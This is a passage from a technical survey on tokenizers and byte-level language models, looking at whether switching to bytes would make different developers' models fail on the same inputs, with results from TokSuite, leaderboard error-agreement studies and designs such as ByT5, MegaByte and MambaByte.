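A baseline can be too flexible to show that models fail together. After the models in case B converge, they all fail on the same 3% of inputs. A baseline could treat those inputs as impossible and the other 97% as trivial, which would make the errors look independent again. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement in this way.

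For a related reason, Toups and colleagues leave difficulty out of their main baseline. What is hard for one type of model may be easy for another. If a sample contained only subword models, for instance, adjusting for difficulty would treat spelling questions as simply hard, and the results would no longer show the effect of tokens hiding letters from the models.

The second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows this effect of the sample. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When the researchers analysed only the forests, they did not appear correlated, because the method attributed their shared errors to difficult cases. The correlation appeared once the sample included other types of model that got some of those cases right. OpenAI's language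 models showed the same pattern when the researchers added models from other developers.

If nearly all models read bytes, researchers could also mistake a defect shared by byte-level models for a set of hard questions. They would need to keep some subword models in the comparison to detect the defect.

Jo and colleagues take one result from the larger dataset as evidence of some real monoculture. A version of the method with two kinds of ability sorted the models into two clusters, which matched the models' origins better than their strengths in particular subjects. For the smaller dataset, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect a correlation. They recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

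### Evidence that would separate the cases

The most direct test would be to train several model families twice, once with their own vocabularies and once on bytes, with everything else unchanged, and give all the models the same questions. Researchers could then compare the number of joint failures in the two sets of models without estimating how many to expect if failures were independent. The result would still depend on the questions and could differ between a test full of typos and one full of arithmetic.

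In case A, the byte-level version of each model would fail on few inputs that its subword version got right, and joint failure would stay about the same or fall. In case B, single-model error would barely change, but each model's failures would move to inputs that the other byte-level models also get wrong. In case C, single-model error would fall, but new joint failures would appear on inputs that share a byte-related property, such as script or length. A real switch could produce all three effects at once on different kinds of input, so researchers would have to count failures separately for spelling, arithmetic, rare strings and so on.

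Some failures would change between training runs even if the tokenizer stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors that come from the training sample, which tend to return each time a developer retrains on it, from errors that come from randomness in training, which can vanish in the next run. To attribute a change in failures to the tokenizer, a developer would therefore need to train each version several times and check that failures differ more between the subword and byte-level models than they usually do between two runs of the same version.

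The test would also need many questions, because before the switch in case B, all three models are wrong together on only about three questions in a thousand. Bommasani and colleagues found that counts of joint failures vary a good deal even in tightly controlled experiments.

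## What is known about tokenizers and differences in error

No published study seems to have trained several model families both with their own vocabularies and on bytes. The closest substitute is TokSuite, a set of 14 models by Altıntaş and colleagues that differ only in their tokenizers. One of the models uses ByT5's tokenizer, so it reads single bytes. TokSuite shows how a tokenizer affects a model's error rate. Joint failure depends on whether models with different tokenizers get different questions wrong, and there is much less evidence on that.

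### The TokSuite experiment

The 14 models have the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion parameters in addition to the embedding tables. All started from the same random values, and a string shared by several vocabularies started with the same embedding row in each of those models. The models trained on documents from the same collections of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi web text, in the same order. Each trained on the same number of tokens, 40% of them English.

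To build the test, Altıntaş and colleagues began with 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The number of days in a week is", which native speakers translated into the other four languages. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The native speakers then altered the questions in ways real users might, such as adding typos, typing Turkish on an English keyboard, writing Chinese in Latin letters and swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. This produced about 5,000 items. The changes usually alter the tokens but not the right answer.

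The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy,

relative drop = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is a model's accuracy on the original questions and A₁ is its accuracy on the altered ones. A model that gets 80% of the originals right but only 60% of the altered versions has a drop of 0.25.

The table shows seven of the 14 tokenizers. "Noise" covers typos, scanning errors and missing spaces, and "Unicode styling" covers decorative characters such as circled or upside-down letters. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the original accuracy by one minus the average drop. Altıntaş and colleagues do not report it.

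| Tokenizer | Original accuracy | Average drop | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling | Estimated accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| ByT5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| XGLM | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
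| Qwen-3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

TokenMonster has the smallest drop, even though its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and its developer built it from English text alone. Most tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them alike. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its model benefits because the same word maps to the same tokens more often.

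However, a model with a small drop in accuracy can still make many errors. TokenMonster and ByT5 have the two lowest accuracies on the original questions, so their accuracy has less room to fall. The rough estimates in the last column put all 14 models between 62% and 67% accuracy on the altered questions, with TokenMonster and ByT5 in the lower half of that range.

This measure can improve even when a model gets worse. Altıntaş and colleagues took their Gemma-2 model and applied an algorithm by Phan and colleagues that converts token probabilities into byte probabilities. The average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, the same as TokenMonster's. But accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so by the same rough estimate the model got fewer altered questions right than before.

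### The byte-level model and Unicode styling

The model with ByT5's tokenizer handles some changes to text much better than most models. English spelling errors, such as a wrong vowel, reduce its accuracy by 0.06, compared with an average of 0.14. Scanning errors in Chinese text reduce it by 0.11, compared with an average of 0.24. Invisible characters in Chinese text slightly raise its accuracy.

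Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this strength to the absence of fragmentation, because a typo changes only a few bytes. Their results fit this explanation in Turkish, where the byte-level model loses 0.11 to typos and the average model loses 0.17. The results do not fit in English, where the byte-level model loses 0.17 to typos, slightly more than the average of 0.15, and 0.19 to slips onto a neighbouring key, against an average of 0.18. English words are common in all the training data, which may help the subword models handle misspelled versions of them.

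Unicode styling causes the largest drop, 0.53 on average. The drop is between 0.51 and 0.61 for 13 of the 14 models, including the byte-level model, at 0.53. UTF-8 stores a circled "P" as three bytes, none of which is the byte for an ordinary "P". A byte-level model has to learn from its training data that the two characters are related, just as a subword model does.

XGLM, a tokenizer from Meta, is the exception, with a drop of 0.11. Before splitting the text, it applies NFKC, a standard conversion that turns many styled characters into plain ones. On the styles that NFKC converts, XGLM's average drop is 0.09, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for the others. On other formatting changes, such as upside-down letters or a space after every letter, XGLM has the largest average drop.

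XGLM's advantage therefore comes from a rule that runs before the vocabulary is used. A developer could apply the same rule to the input of a byte-level model, so this difference between models might survive a switch to bytes. However, the rule turns a superscript "2" into an ordinary "2", so the model can never write the original character.

### Model size, training text and random seeds

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with Llama-3.2's tokenizer. The average drop was 0.26 for the models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 for the model with seven billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size does.

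The improvement from one billion to seven billion parameters is as large as the difference between Llama-3.2's tokenizer and ByT5's. The larger model also answered more of the original questions correctly, 93% compared with 87%, so its error rate on altered questions must have fallen by more than the smaller drop in accuracy suggests. English noise caused a drop of 0.20 in the smallest model and 0.09 in the largest.

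Random chance in training also affects the average drop. A random seed is the number that determines a model's starting values, and changing it produces a slightly different model from the same recipe. Three versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model with different seeds had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall within this range, including those of GPT-4o, Qwen-3 and Tekken. ByT5, XGLM and two others are just outside it at 0.22, and only TokenMonster is far outside it.

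Altıntaş and colleagues report that most differences between tokenizers are statistically significant. But only one tokenizer has more than one run, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two others could still come from the random seed.

A further experiment gave four models the same text instead of the same number of tokens. In the main experiment, the tokenizer of Comma, an open model, had a drop of 0.22, while Llama-3.2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3 all had 0.26. With equal text, the four drops were between 0.23 and 0.25, and Llama-3.2 had the smallest. Altıntaş and colleagues took this to confirm that the amount of text hardly affects robustness. The order of the four tokenizers also changed between the two experiments.

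Longer training helps with some failures more than others. Altıntaş and colleagues tested 20 existing models, many of which had far more training than their own. Mathematical notation lowered performance by an average of 0.09 in the existing models, compared with 0.22 in their own, but Unicode styling still lowered it by 0.46.

One of the 20 was Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a byte-level model that combines bytes into longer units internally. Its average drop was 0.21, against 0.16 for the whole group. Bolmo, a byte-level model from the Allen Institute for AI that also groups bytes, was tested only in English. Its smaller version had a drop of 0.23 on noisy English text, more than any of the 14 TokSuite models. These results suggest that reading bytes is not enough to make a model robust, but they do not isolate the effect of reading bytes, because the models also differ in training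 data and many other ways.

### Differences between languages

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that tokenizers have a real effect, at least on prediction error. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* reports on 123 models trained with 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison each have 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on the same data, with the same number of tokens and the same settings. All 54 tokenizers have learned vocabularies, so none of the models reads single bytes.

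The researchers measured bits per byte in 31 languages and retrained models for five of the tokenizers with new seeds. In every language, prediction error varied more between tokenizers than between seeds. On a grammar test, the same was true in 21 of 24 languages. The tokenizer's effect is consistent but small next to the differences between languages, which account for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte.

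A tokenizer that works well in one language may do poorly in another. The researchers ranked the 54 tokenizers separately for each language and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.418, so a tokenizer that beats another in one language also beats it in a second language about 71% of the time. Sixteen different tokenizers came first in at least one language.

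Languages with little training data were the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text also increased prediction error in all 31 languages, and the increase tended to be larger for languages with little model training data. If one developer's tokenizer suits Bengali and another's suits Ukrainian, their models may be weak in different places. A switch to bytes would remove this source of variety, although the developers' training data would still favour some languages over others.

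### Average accuracy and shared failures

These averages don't show whether two models fail on the same questions. By the rough estimate above, the TokSuite models with ByT5's and Llama-3.2's tokenizers get about 38% and 36% of the altered questions wrong. With those averages, both models could be wrong on anywhere from none of the questions to about 36% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 14%.

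The choice of questions also hides some shared failures. Altıntaş and colleagues kept an original question only if more than 70% of their models (at least 10 of 14) answered it correctly. This makes sense for measuring the damage done by a typo, but it removes questions that most models get wrong even in clean text, so the benchmark cannot measure how common such questions are.

A few worked examples give counts for individual questions. The table also gives the chance that two of the 14 models, picked at random, both fail.

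| Change to the question | Models that fail | Chance that two random models both fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Turkey's capital is" becomes "Turkey's capital turns out to be" | 3 | 3% |
| "week" becomes "weak" in the question about days | 6 | 16% |
| The unit m^3 appears in basic LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics | 6 | 16% |
| The same unit has braces around the 3 | 12 | 73% |
| A drawing made of letters and lines replaces the formula for methane | 12 | 73% |

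When "week" is changed to "weak", about half of the models recover and the other six fail. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that both words have their own tokens, so the models receive a different familiar word rather than odd pieces of a misspelled one. The tokenizers could have caused the six failures, but a new seed might also change which models fail.

All 14 models identified m^3 as a unit of volume when it was written in plain text. When the notation included braces, only the models with TokenMonster's and Qwen-3's tokenizers still did. The byte-level model and 11 subword models failed, so having different vocabularies did little to prevent joint failure on this question.

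These examples show that failures can be scattered among models with different vocabularies or shared by nearly all of them. They do not show how often each occurs, because they were chosen to illustrate particular points rather than sampled at random.

### A test with the released models

Altıntaş and colleagues have published their 14 models and their benchmark, so other researchers could measure the overlap directly. They would run every model on all the items and record which answer it chose. For each pair of models, they would then calculate

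b = (number of items that both models get wrong) / (number of items).

They could also check how often the two models choose the same wrong answer. Since some failures change with the seed alone, they would need to compare three kinds of pairs.

| Pair of models | Overlap in failures |
|---|---|
| Same subword tokenizer, different seeds | b₁ |
| Different subword tokenizers, different seeds | b₂ |
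| Both byte-level, different seeds | b₃ |

If b₁ is no higher than b₂ for models with similar error rates, changing the vocabulary adds no more variety in errors than changing the seed does, and developers would lose no useful variety by sharing a tokenizer. If b₁ is clearly higher, different vocabularies make the models' failures differ more than new seeds do.

The difference b₃ − b₂ measures the effect of bytes more directly, because it is the change in joint failure when two models with different vocabularies both switch to reading bytes. It also reflects any change in accuracy, so the researchers would also need each model's own error rate to tell case A, where separate defects disappear, from case B, where failures move to the same inputs.

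The existing models are not quite enough for this, because TokSuite has only one model with ByT5's tokenizer. Researchers would have to train at least one more with a new seed. The 14 models also share their starting values, which may make their failures more alike, so the subword models would need new seeds as well. Altıntaş and colleagues have published their training code, and each run takes three to five days on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

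The byte-level model also learned from far less text than the others. If two byte-level models failed on the same items, it might be because both had learned too little. A fair comparison would need byte-level and subword models trained on the same text.

The benchmark's roughly 5,000 items also come from only 264 original questions, counting each translation separately. If both models fail on the same 20% of items, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.6 percentage points if every item were independent, and about 2.5 points if all versions of a question succeeded or failed together. The true standard error is probably between these, so the test could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

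The TokSuite models have the same training data and settings, unlike models from different companies. This makes the tokenizer's effect easier to see, but may also make it look more important than it is in practice. If two companies' models already fail on different questions because of their data, a common tokenizer might make their failures overlap only slightly more.

### Agreement between existing models

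Studies of existing models cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect, but they show how similar different models' errors already are. Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, had 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

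Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. On HELM it averaged 0.60. Each question there has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the average was 0.42, compared with 0.127 for random picks. Agreement was above the random level for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

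Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. More strangely, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

A regression estimates how much each factor affects error agreement between two models while holding the others constant. For models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, it predicts an agreement of 0.40 between two models of average size and accuracy from different companies with different architectures. A shared architecture adds 0.076 and a shared company adds 0.066, bringing the prediction to 0.54 for models that share both.

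On HELM, accuracy has a larger effect. Predicted agreement is 0.60 for two average models from different companies and 0.74 for two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 0.022. Better models may converge on the same mistakes regardless of who builds them, or the questions they still get wrong may be those with the most tempting wrong answers.

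The full regressions do not include the tokenizer. Those for the Hugging Face models include company, architecture, size, generation, accuracy and whether a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Models with the same architecture often share a tokenizer and training data, so the 0.076 may include some effect of all three. But architecture is not a reliable stand-in for the tokenizer, since the TokSuite models have one architecture and 14 tokenizers.

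Researchers could add the tokenizer as a factor, because the tokenizers of open models are public. Some companies reuse another company's vocabulary, which produces pairs of models that share a vocabulary but not a developer. If these pairs agreed more than similar pairs with different vocabularies, that would suggest a tokenizer effect. The evidence would still be weaker than a controlled experiment, because companies that reuse a tokenizer may also copy other parts of the training recipe.

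Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors affect hiring, using 20 language models to rate 60 résumés. If 20 firms each ranked the applicants independently at random and interviewed the top quarter, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any firm, so these rejections were not necessarily all errors. But the firms' decisions were still far from independent, even though the models came from five companies.

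### Correlated forecasts

A newer study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), found even stronger similarity. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

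The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence, and found almost the same average correlation without them.

These correlations look high partly because of how Spiro defines the error. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they tend to move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half the questions resolve as "yes" and two models choose their forecasts independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

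0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

Two unrelated and useless forecasters would therefore have a higher error correlation than any pair in the study. Real forecasts contain some information about the outcome, which changes the expected correlation, but zero is clearly the wrong baseline. Spiro compares the results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

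The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, because all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not test them separately. A common vocabulary is unlikely to explain the bias, because the models come from three developers with their own tokenizers.

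### The room left for a tokenizer effect

On clean exam questions, most of the agreement between models seems to have causes other than a shared tokenizer. On average, two Hugging Face models from different companies with different architectures have an error agreement of 0.40, which is 0.27 above chance. Some of these pairs share parts of a vocabulary through reuse, but many do not. A shared architecture and company together add another 0.14, but this figure combines any effect of the tokenizer with the effects of training data and everything else such models have in common. A shared tokenizer alone would probably add no more than a few percentage points of agreement on questions like these.

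Error agreement only counts questions that both models already get wrong. A tokenizer could also change how often that happens. For two models with the same error rate e, the correlation formula from the three cases can be rearranged to

b = e² + r × e(1 − e),

where r is the correlation between their errors and b is the probability that both are wrong. If a common tokenizer raised r by 0.1 and left e unchanged, joint failure would rise by about 0.5 percentage points at an error rate of 5%. At 36%, roughly the rate of the Llama-3.2 model on altered questions, it would rise by 2.3 points. The same change in correlation therefore matters more on difficult input than on clean text.

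Differences between tokenizers can have only a limited effect on errors for difficult input that nearly all models get wrong, such as mathematical notation in braces. They could matter more for ordinary typos and languages with little training data, where some tokenizers do better than others and one model might succeed where another fails. The existing averages are consistent with either a substantial effect in these cases or no more effect than changing the random seed.

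## Designs that read single bytes or fixed-size groups

Reading bytes instead of tokens makes a model's input much longer. English text has roughly four bytes per token, but the ratio can differ widely in other languages. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) reports 2.5 bytes per token in Maltese, 9.0 in Khmer and 4.1 overall, using the tokenizer of Google's multilingual subword model, mT5.

### The cost of long sequences

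Most language models are Transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position in the text receives information from every earlier position, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so its computation grows in proportion to the length.

A passage of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 bytes long.

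| Work | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (pairs of positions) | 1,000² = 1 million | 4,000² = 16 million | 16 |
| Feed-forward (positions) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Writing the passage (steps) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

For a passage this short, total computation rises by a factor closer to 4 than to 16, because the feed-forward layers account for most of it. Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *MEGABYTE*, put the quadratic part of attention at 1.4% of the computation in GPT-3. With that split, reading bytes would take 0.986 × 4 + 0.014 × 16 = 4.2 times as much computation as reading tokens. The quadratic part takes a larger share in longer texts, so the factor moves towards 16.

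### ByT5

Xue and colleagues at Google made ByT5 by changing mT5 as little as possible. Both models have an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output one unit at a time. In the 582-million-parameter version of mT5, the vocabulary tables take up 66% of the parameters. ByT5 needs hardly any parameters for its vocabulary, so the researchers made its other layers wider to keep the total the same.

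They also changed the training task, in which the model fills in hidden stretches of text. The average stretch went from three tokens to 20 bytes, because three missing bytes would often be too easy to guess.

The third change was to make the encoder three times as deep as the decoder. The large version of mT5 has 24 layers in each, while that of ByT5 has 36 in the encoder and 12 in the decoder. Xue and colleagues suspect that the encoder has to replace the embedding table by learning which strings of bytes form words and what they mean. They trained three smaller byte-level models to compare ways of dividing the layers. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model with the deep encoder scored 78.3% despite having the fewest parameters. The balanced model scored 75.4% and the one with the deep decoder 73.5%. Giving mT5 a deeper encoder improved its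 score by only 0.4 points.

ByT5 was more robust than mT5 to noisy text. The table shows how many percentage points of XNLI accuracy the large version of each model lost when only the test data was noisy.

| Change to the text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each character has a 10% chance of deletion | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Each character has a 20% chance of repetition | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 34.4 | 24.4 |
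| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 |

On clean text, ByT5 was 1.4 points behind mT5, much less than its advantage in any row. But ByT5 also has wider layers than mT5, which may explain part of that advantage. TokSuite, which changed only the tokenizer, found a less consistent advantage.

ByT5 needed about 1.2 times as many operations as mT5 to process a sequence of 1,024 positions, and training took about a third longer. But 1,024 bytes contain only about a quarter as much text as 1,024 tokens, so ByT5 needs nearly five times as many operations for the same amount of text. At inference, it was about as fast as mT5 at converting words to phonetic spelling, but 6.4 to 9.5 times slower on XNLI, where the input is two sentences and the answer is a single digit.

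### MegaByte

Meta's MegaByte shortens the sequence by cutting it into patches of P bytes, with P = 8 in the main text experiments. A large "global" model reads one patch per position. A smaller "local" model predicts the next patch byte by byte, using the global model's output and the earlier bytes in that patch.

The local model is necessary because eight bytes have 256⁸ possible values, too many to assign a probability to each. Predicting the bytes of a patch independently would not work either because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a model that gave "cat" and "dog" equal probability would also produce "cag" and "dot".

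For a text of T bytes, the global model handles T/P patches, so its attention compares (T/P)² pairs. The local model compares P² pairs in each of the T/P patches, or TP in total. Together they compare

T²/P² + TP

pairs. For the 4,000-byte passage this is 250,000 + 32,000 = 282,000, compared with 16 million for a plain byte-level Transformer and 1 million for a subword model.

The feed-forward layers also become cheaper. A Transformer with m parameters uses about 2m operations per position. Since the global model runs only once per patch, MegaByte's cost per byte is

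2(m_global / P + m_local).

MegaByte has 758 million parameters in its global model and 262 million in its local one, but it uses about as much computation per byte as an ordinary model with 357 million parameters. On a collection of old books, it reached 1.000 bits per byte, while an ordinary byte-level Transformer with the same computing budget reached 1.057. Some of this advantage may come from MegaByte's longer context, which was 8,192 bytes compared with the Transformer's 1,024.

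The cuts ignore the content of the text. With eight-byte patches, the word "lowest" can end up in one piece or two.

| Text | Patches |
|---|---|
| the lowest price | "the lowe" + "st price" |
| See the lowest price | "See the " + "lowest p" + "rice" |
| th lowest price | "th lowes" + "t price" |

In the last row, one missing letter shifts every later boundary. Most subword tokenizers recover from a typo at the next space, but MegaByte's patches stay shifted until the end of the text. In Chinese text, eight-byte patches also split some characters, because most Chinese characters take three bytes and eight is not a multiple of three.

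Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have to relearn a word for each position it can take in a patch. They tried mixing information between neighbouring bytes before cutting the input into patches, which helped slightly with audio and images but not with scientific papers.

Predictions also get worse towards the end of a patch, where they depend more on the weaker local model. Yu and colleagues ran the model twice, shifting the patches by half their length in the second run, and kept only the predictions from the first half of each patch. This reduced prediction error from 0.908 to 0.893 bits per byte but doubled the computation.

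These errors could differ between developers, because models with different patch sizes divide the same text at different places. Performance alone may not lead developers to choose the same size, since Yu and colleagues found that a wide range of sizes worked about equally well. Even with the same patch size, two companies' models could divide a user's message at different places if the companies put different instructions before it.

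*Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a model that also groups bytes by position, but in stages. The model merges neighbouring positions in pairs seven times, so 2,048 bytes become 16 units, while a separate path preserves the exact bytes. At about 100 million parameters, it reached 1.013 bits per byte on educational web text, compared with 1.046 for a plain byte-level Transformer. The plain Transformer was faster and had a slightly lower error on code, but that difference in error was within the variation between runs.

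### MambaByte and EvaByte

Other designs keep every byte separate and make long sequences cheaper to process. Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *MambaByte*, replaced attention with a memory of fixed size. At each byte k, the model updates its memory h by

h[k] = A[k] h[k−1] + B[k] x[k],

where x[k] represents the new input, A[k] controls how much of the old memory remains and B[k] controls what the model adds. Cost therefore grows in proportion to length, and 4,000 bytes need four times as many updates as 1,000 tokens, not sixteen times as many.

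MambaByte had lower prediction error than MegaByte on all five text collections when both used the same computation per byte. On old books, it scored 0.930 bits per byte against MegaByte's 1.000. It also handled most kinds of noise better than a subword Mamba model trained with a similar amount of computation. When characters had a 30% chance of being swapped, perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose by 631 for the subword model and by 29 for MambaByte. Repeated characters hurt both models about equally.

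MambaByte still generates text one byte at a time. To speed this up, Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues had a small subword model draft the text and MambaByte check it, which made generation 2.6 times faster. The check accepts any byte that ranks among MambaByte's top candidates, so the subword model's draft, and through it that model's vocabulary, can influence the final text.

EvaByte is much larger, with 6.5 billion parameters. Its attention layers divide earlier text into blocks and keep a summary of each. Its eight outputs predict the next eight bytes together, and HKUNLP reports that it generates text up to twice as fast as subword models.

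HKUNLP demonstrated the prompt boundary problem by cutting off the same Python function at eight slightly different points. EvaByte continued it the same way each time, while Qwen2.5-7B's continuations diverged and some contained broken code. This is a single example chosen by EvaByte's developers, but the result is to be expected, since EvaByte has no tokens for a prompt to split.

An unfinished version of EvaByte made a different kind of error when it misspelled the variable "numbers" as "numbirs" in code and then used "numbir" for "number". A subword model with a token for "numbers" normally writes the whole word in one step, so it has fewer chances to misspell it. HKUNLP attributes the typos to unstable training, and they may be rare in the finished model.

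### Ordinary Transformers on bytes

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether byte-level models need a special architecture. Their models process every byte separately in every layer. Three of every four layers use a fixed-size memory, somewhat like Mamba's, and the fourth uses full attention. The subword models used for comparison have the same structure, a vocabulary of 49,152 entries, and an average of 4.56 bytes per token.

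The byte-level models have two additions. The first, hash embeddings, gives each byte some local context. The model looks up one row for the current byte and one for each of the strings formed by the last five, six, seven and eight bytes, then averages the five rows. There are about a trillion possible five-byte strings, so a fixed formula called a hash function assigns each string to one of 32,768 rows, and many unrelated strings share a row.

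The second addition changes the first 30% of training, when the model averages the embeddings of every four bytes into a single input and predicts which four bytes come next, but not their order. The rest of training is normal. Because each position in the first stage covers four bytes, the model sees 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much text over the same number of positions.

The byte-level models had lower prediction error than subword models with the same number of parameters, but the subword models were always better when both were trained with the same amount of computation.

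The subword models in this comparison had neither addition. The effect can be roughly estimated from the curves that Wang, Luo and colleagues fitted to their results. At about 240 million parameters, with the best amount of training text for each model, the curves give 1.05 bits per byte for the byte-level model and 1.13 for the subword model. A subword model with both additions would reach 1.10, so the additions account for about a third of the byte-level model's lead. The byte-level model would also need about nine times as much training computation as the plain subword model.

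Much of the remaining lead seems to come from this extra computation. When Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the text through subword models' layers four times, most of the difference in prediction error disappeared. These models also answered questions more accurately than the standard byte-level ones.

### Spelling scores

Spelling and character editing show a much larger difference. The table gives average scores on CUTE.

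| Model size | Subword | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 400 million | 70.8% | 99.2% |
| 700 million | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 99.9% |

All these models were trained on CUTE-style tasks in a final round, so the scores show how well each kind of model can learn such tasks, not how well it would do without that training. The subword models still did poorly on some tasks. The largest one swapped letters correctly in only 18% of real words, compared with 100% for its byte-level counterpart.

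The same subword model succeeded on 89.5% of random strings, likely because tokenizers split them into small pieces, which leaves more of the letters visible. It also swapped whole words correctly 98.8% of the time. These results suggest that its errors come from tokens hiding the spelling of words, a weakness common to all subword models, rather than from a general difficulty with following editing instructions.

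### Word-like positions

The only word boundaries a byte-level model receives are the spaces and punctuation in the text, but it may learn to use its own. Wang, Luo and colleagues had their one-billion-parameter byte-level model copy phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated near the last letter of each original word, and the model repeatedly attended to the same few positions while copying several letters. The test used only ten phrases, all made of five-letter words, so it does not show how consistently this happens in ordinary text.

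A second experiment tested whether these positions carry enough information for the model to work with. The researchers used a smaller model to find bytes that were hard to predict and started a new group at each one, making the sequence about four times shorter. They then averaged the larger model's internal values within each group and ran seven of its 28 layers on the averages alone. With no further training, performance stayed close to normal when those seven were late layers.

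The same treatment badly damaged the subword model, but that model also lost much more detail. A group of four tokens covers about 18 bytes, while a group in the byte-level model covers about four.

If byte-level models from different developers all learn word-like units, they may process text in similar ways even without a shared vocabulary. *Byte Language Models* provides some indirect evidence for this. The paper's own model, Meta's BLT and two versions of H-Net (which learns where to group bytes) had nearly the same distribution of prediction errors, with errors below 0.1 bits on 55% to 60% of bytes in each model. The models may still make their largest errors on different bytes.

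Subword models may also be more alike than their vocabularies suggest, in which case switching to bytes would remove less variety than it appears to. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared their tokenizer with those of Llama, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 and found that the four place most of their token boundaries at the same points.

### Choices left to developers

All five main designs remove the learned list of word pieces, but developers still have to make other choices.

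| Design | What replaces the vocabulary | Where developers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Single bytes and a deep encoder | Balance of encoder and decoder; length of hidden stretches |
| MegaByte | Patches of equal length | Patch size; sizes of the global and local models |
| MambaByte | Single bytes and a fixed-size memory | Memory size; choice of drafting model |
| EvaByte | Single bytes and summaries of earlier text | Size of the blocks; number of bytes predicted together |
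| *Byte Language Models* | Single bytes and hashed strings | String lengths; number of rows; hash function |

Most of these choices affect how well a model works in general and have no obvious link to particular strings. Patch size and the hash function are more like a vocabulary, because they can affect some strings and not others. Two strings that share a row under one developer's hash function may have separate rows under another's, so one model could confuse them when the other does not. This probably does less harm than an under-trained token, because the model also receives the individual bytes and looks up strings of four different lengths. Nobody seems to have tested whether such collisions cause errors.

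## Designs that choose where groups begin and end

MegaByte's patches all have the same length, so a word can end up in one patch or two depending on how many bytes come before it. Other designs place patch boundaries according to the text. This keeps more words whole, but it also brings back a rule for dividing text, which tokenizers have and plain byte-level models don't, and which can differ between developers.

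### Two small models around a large one

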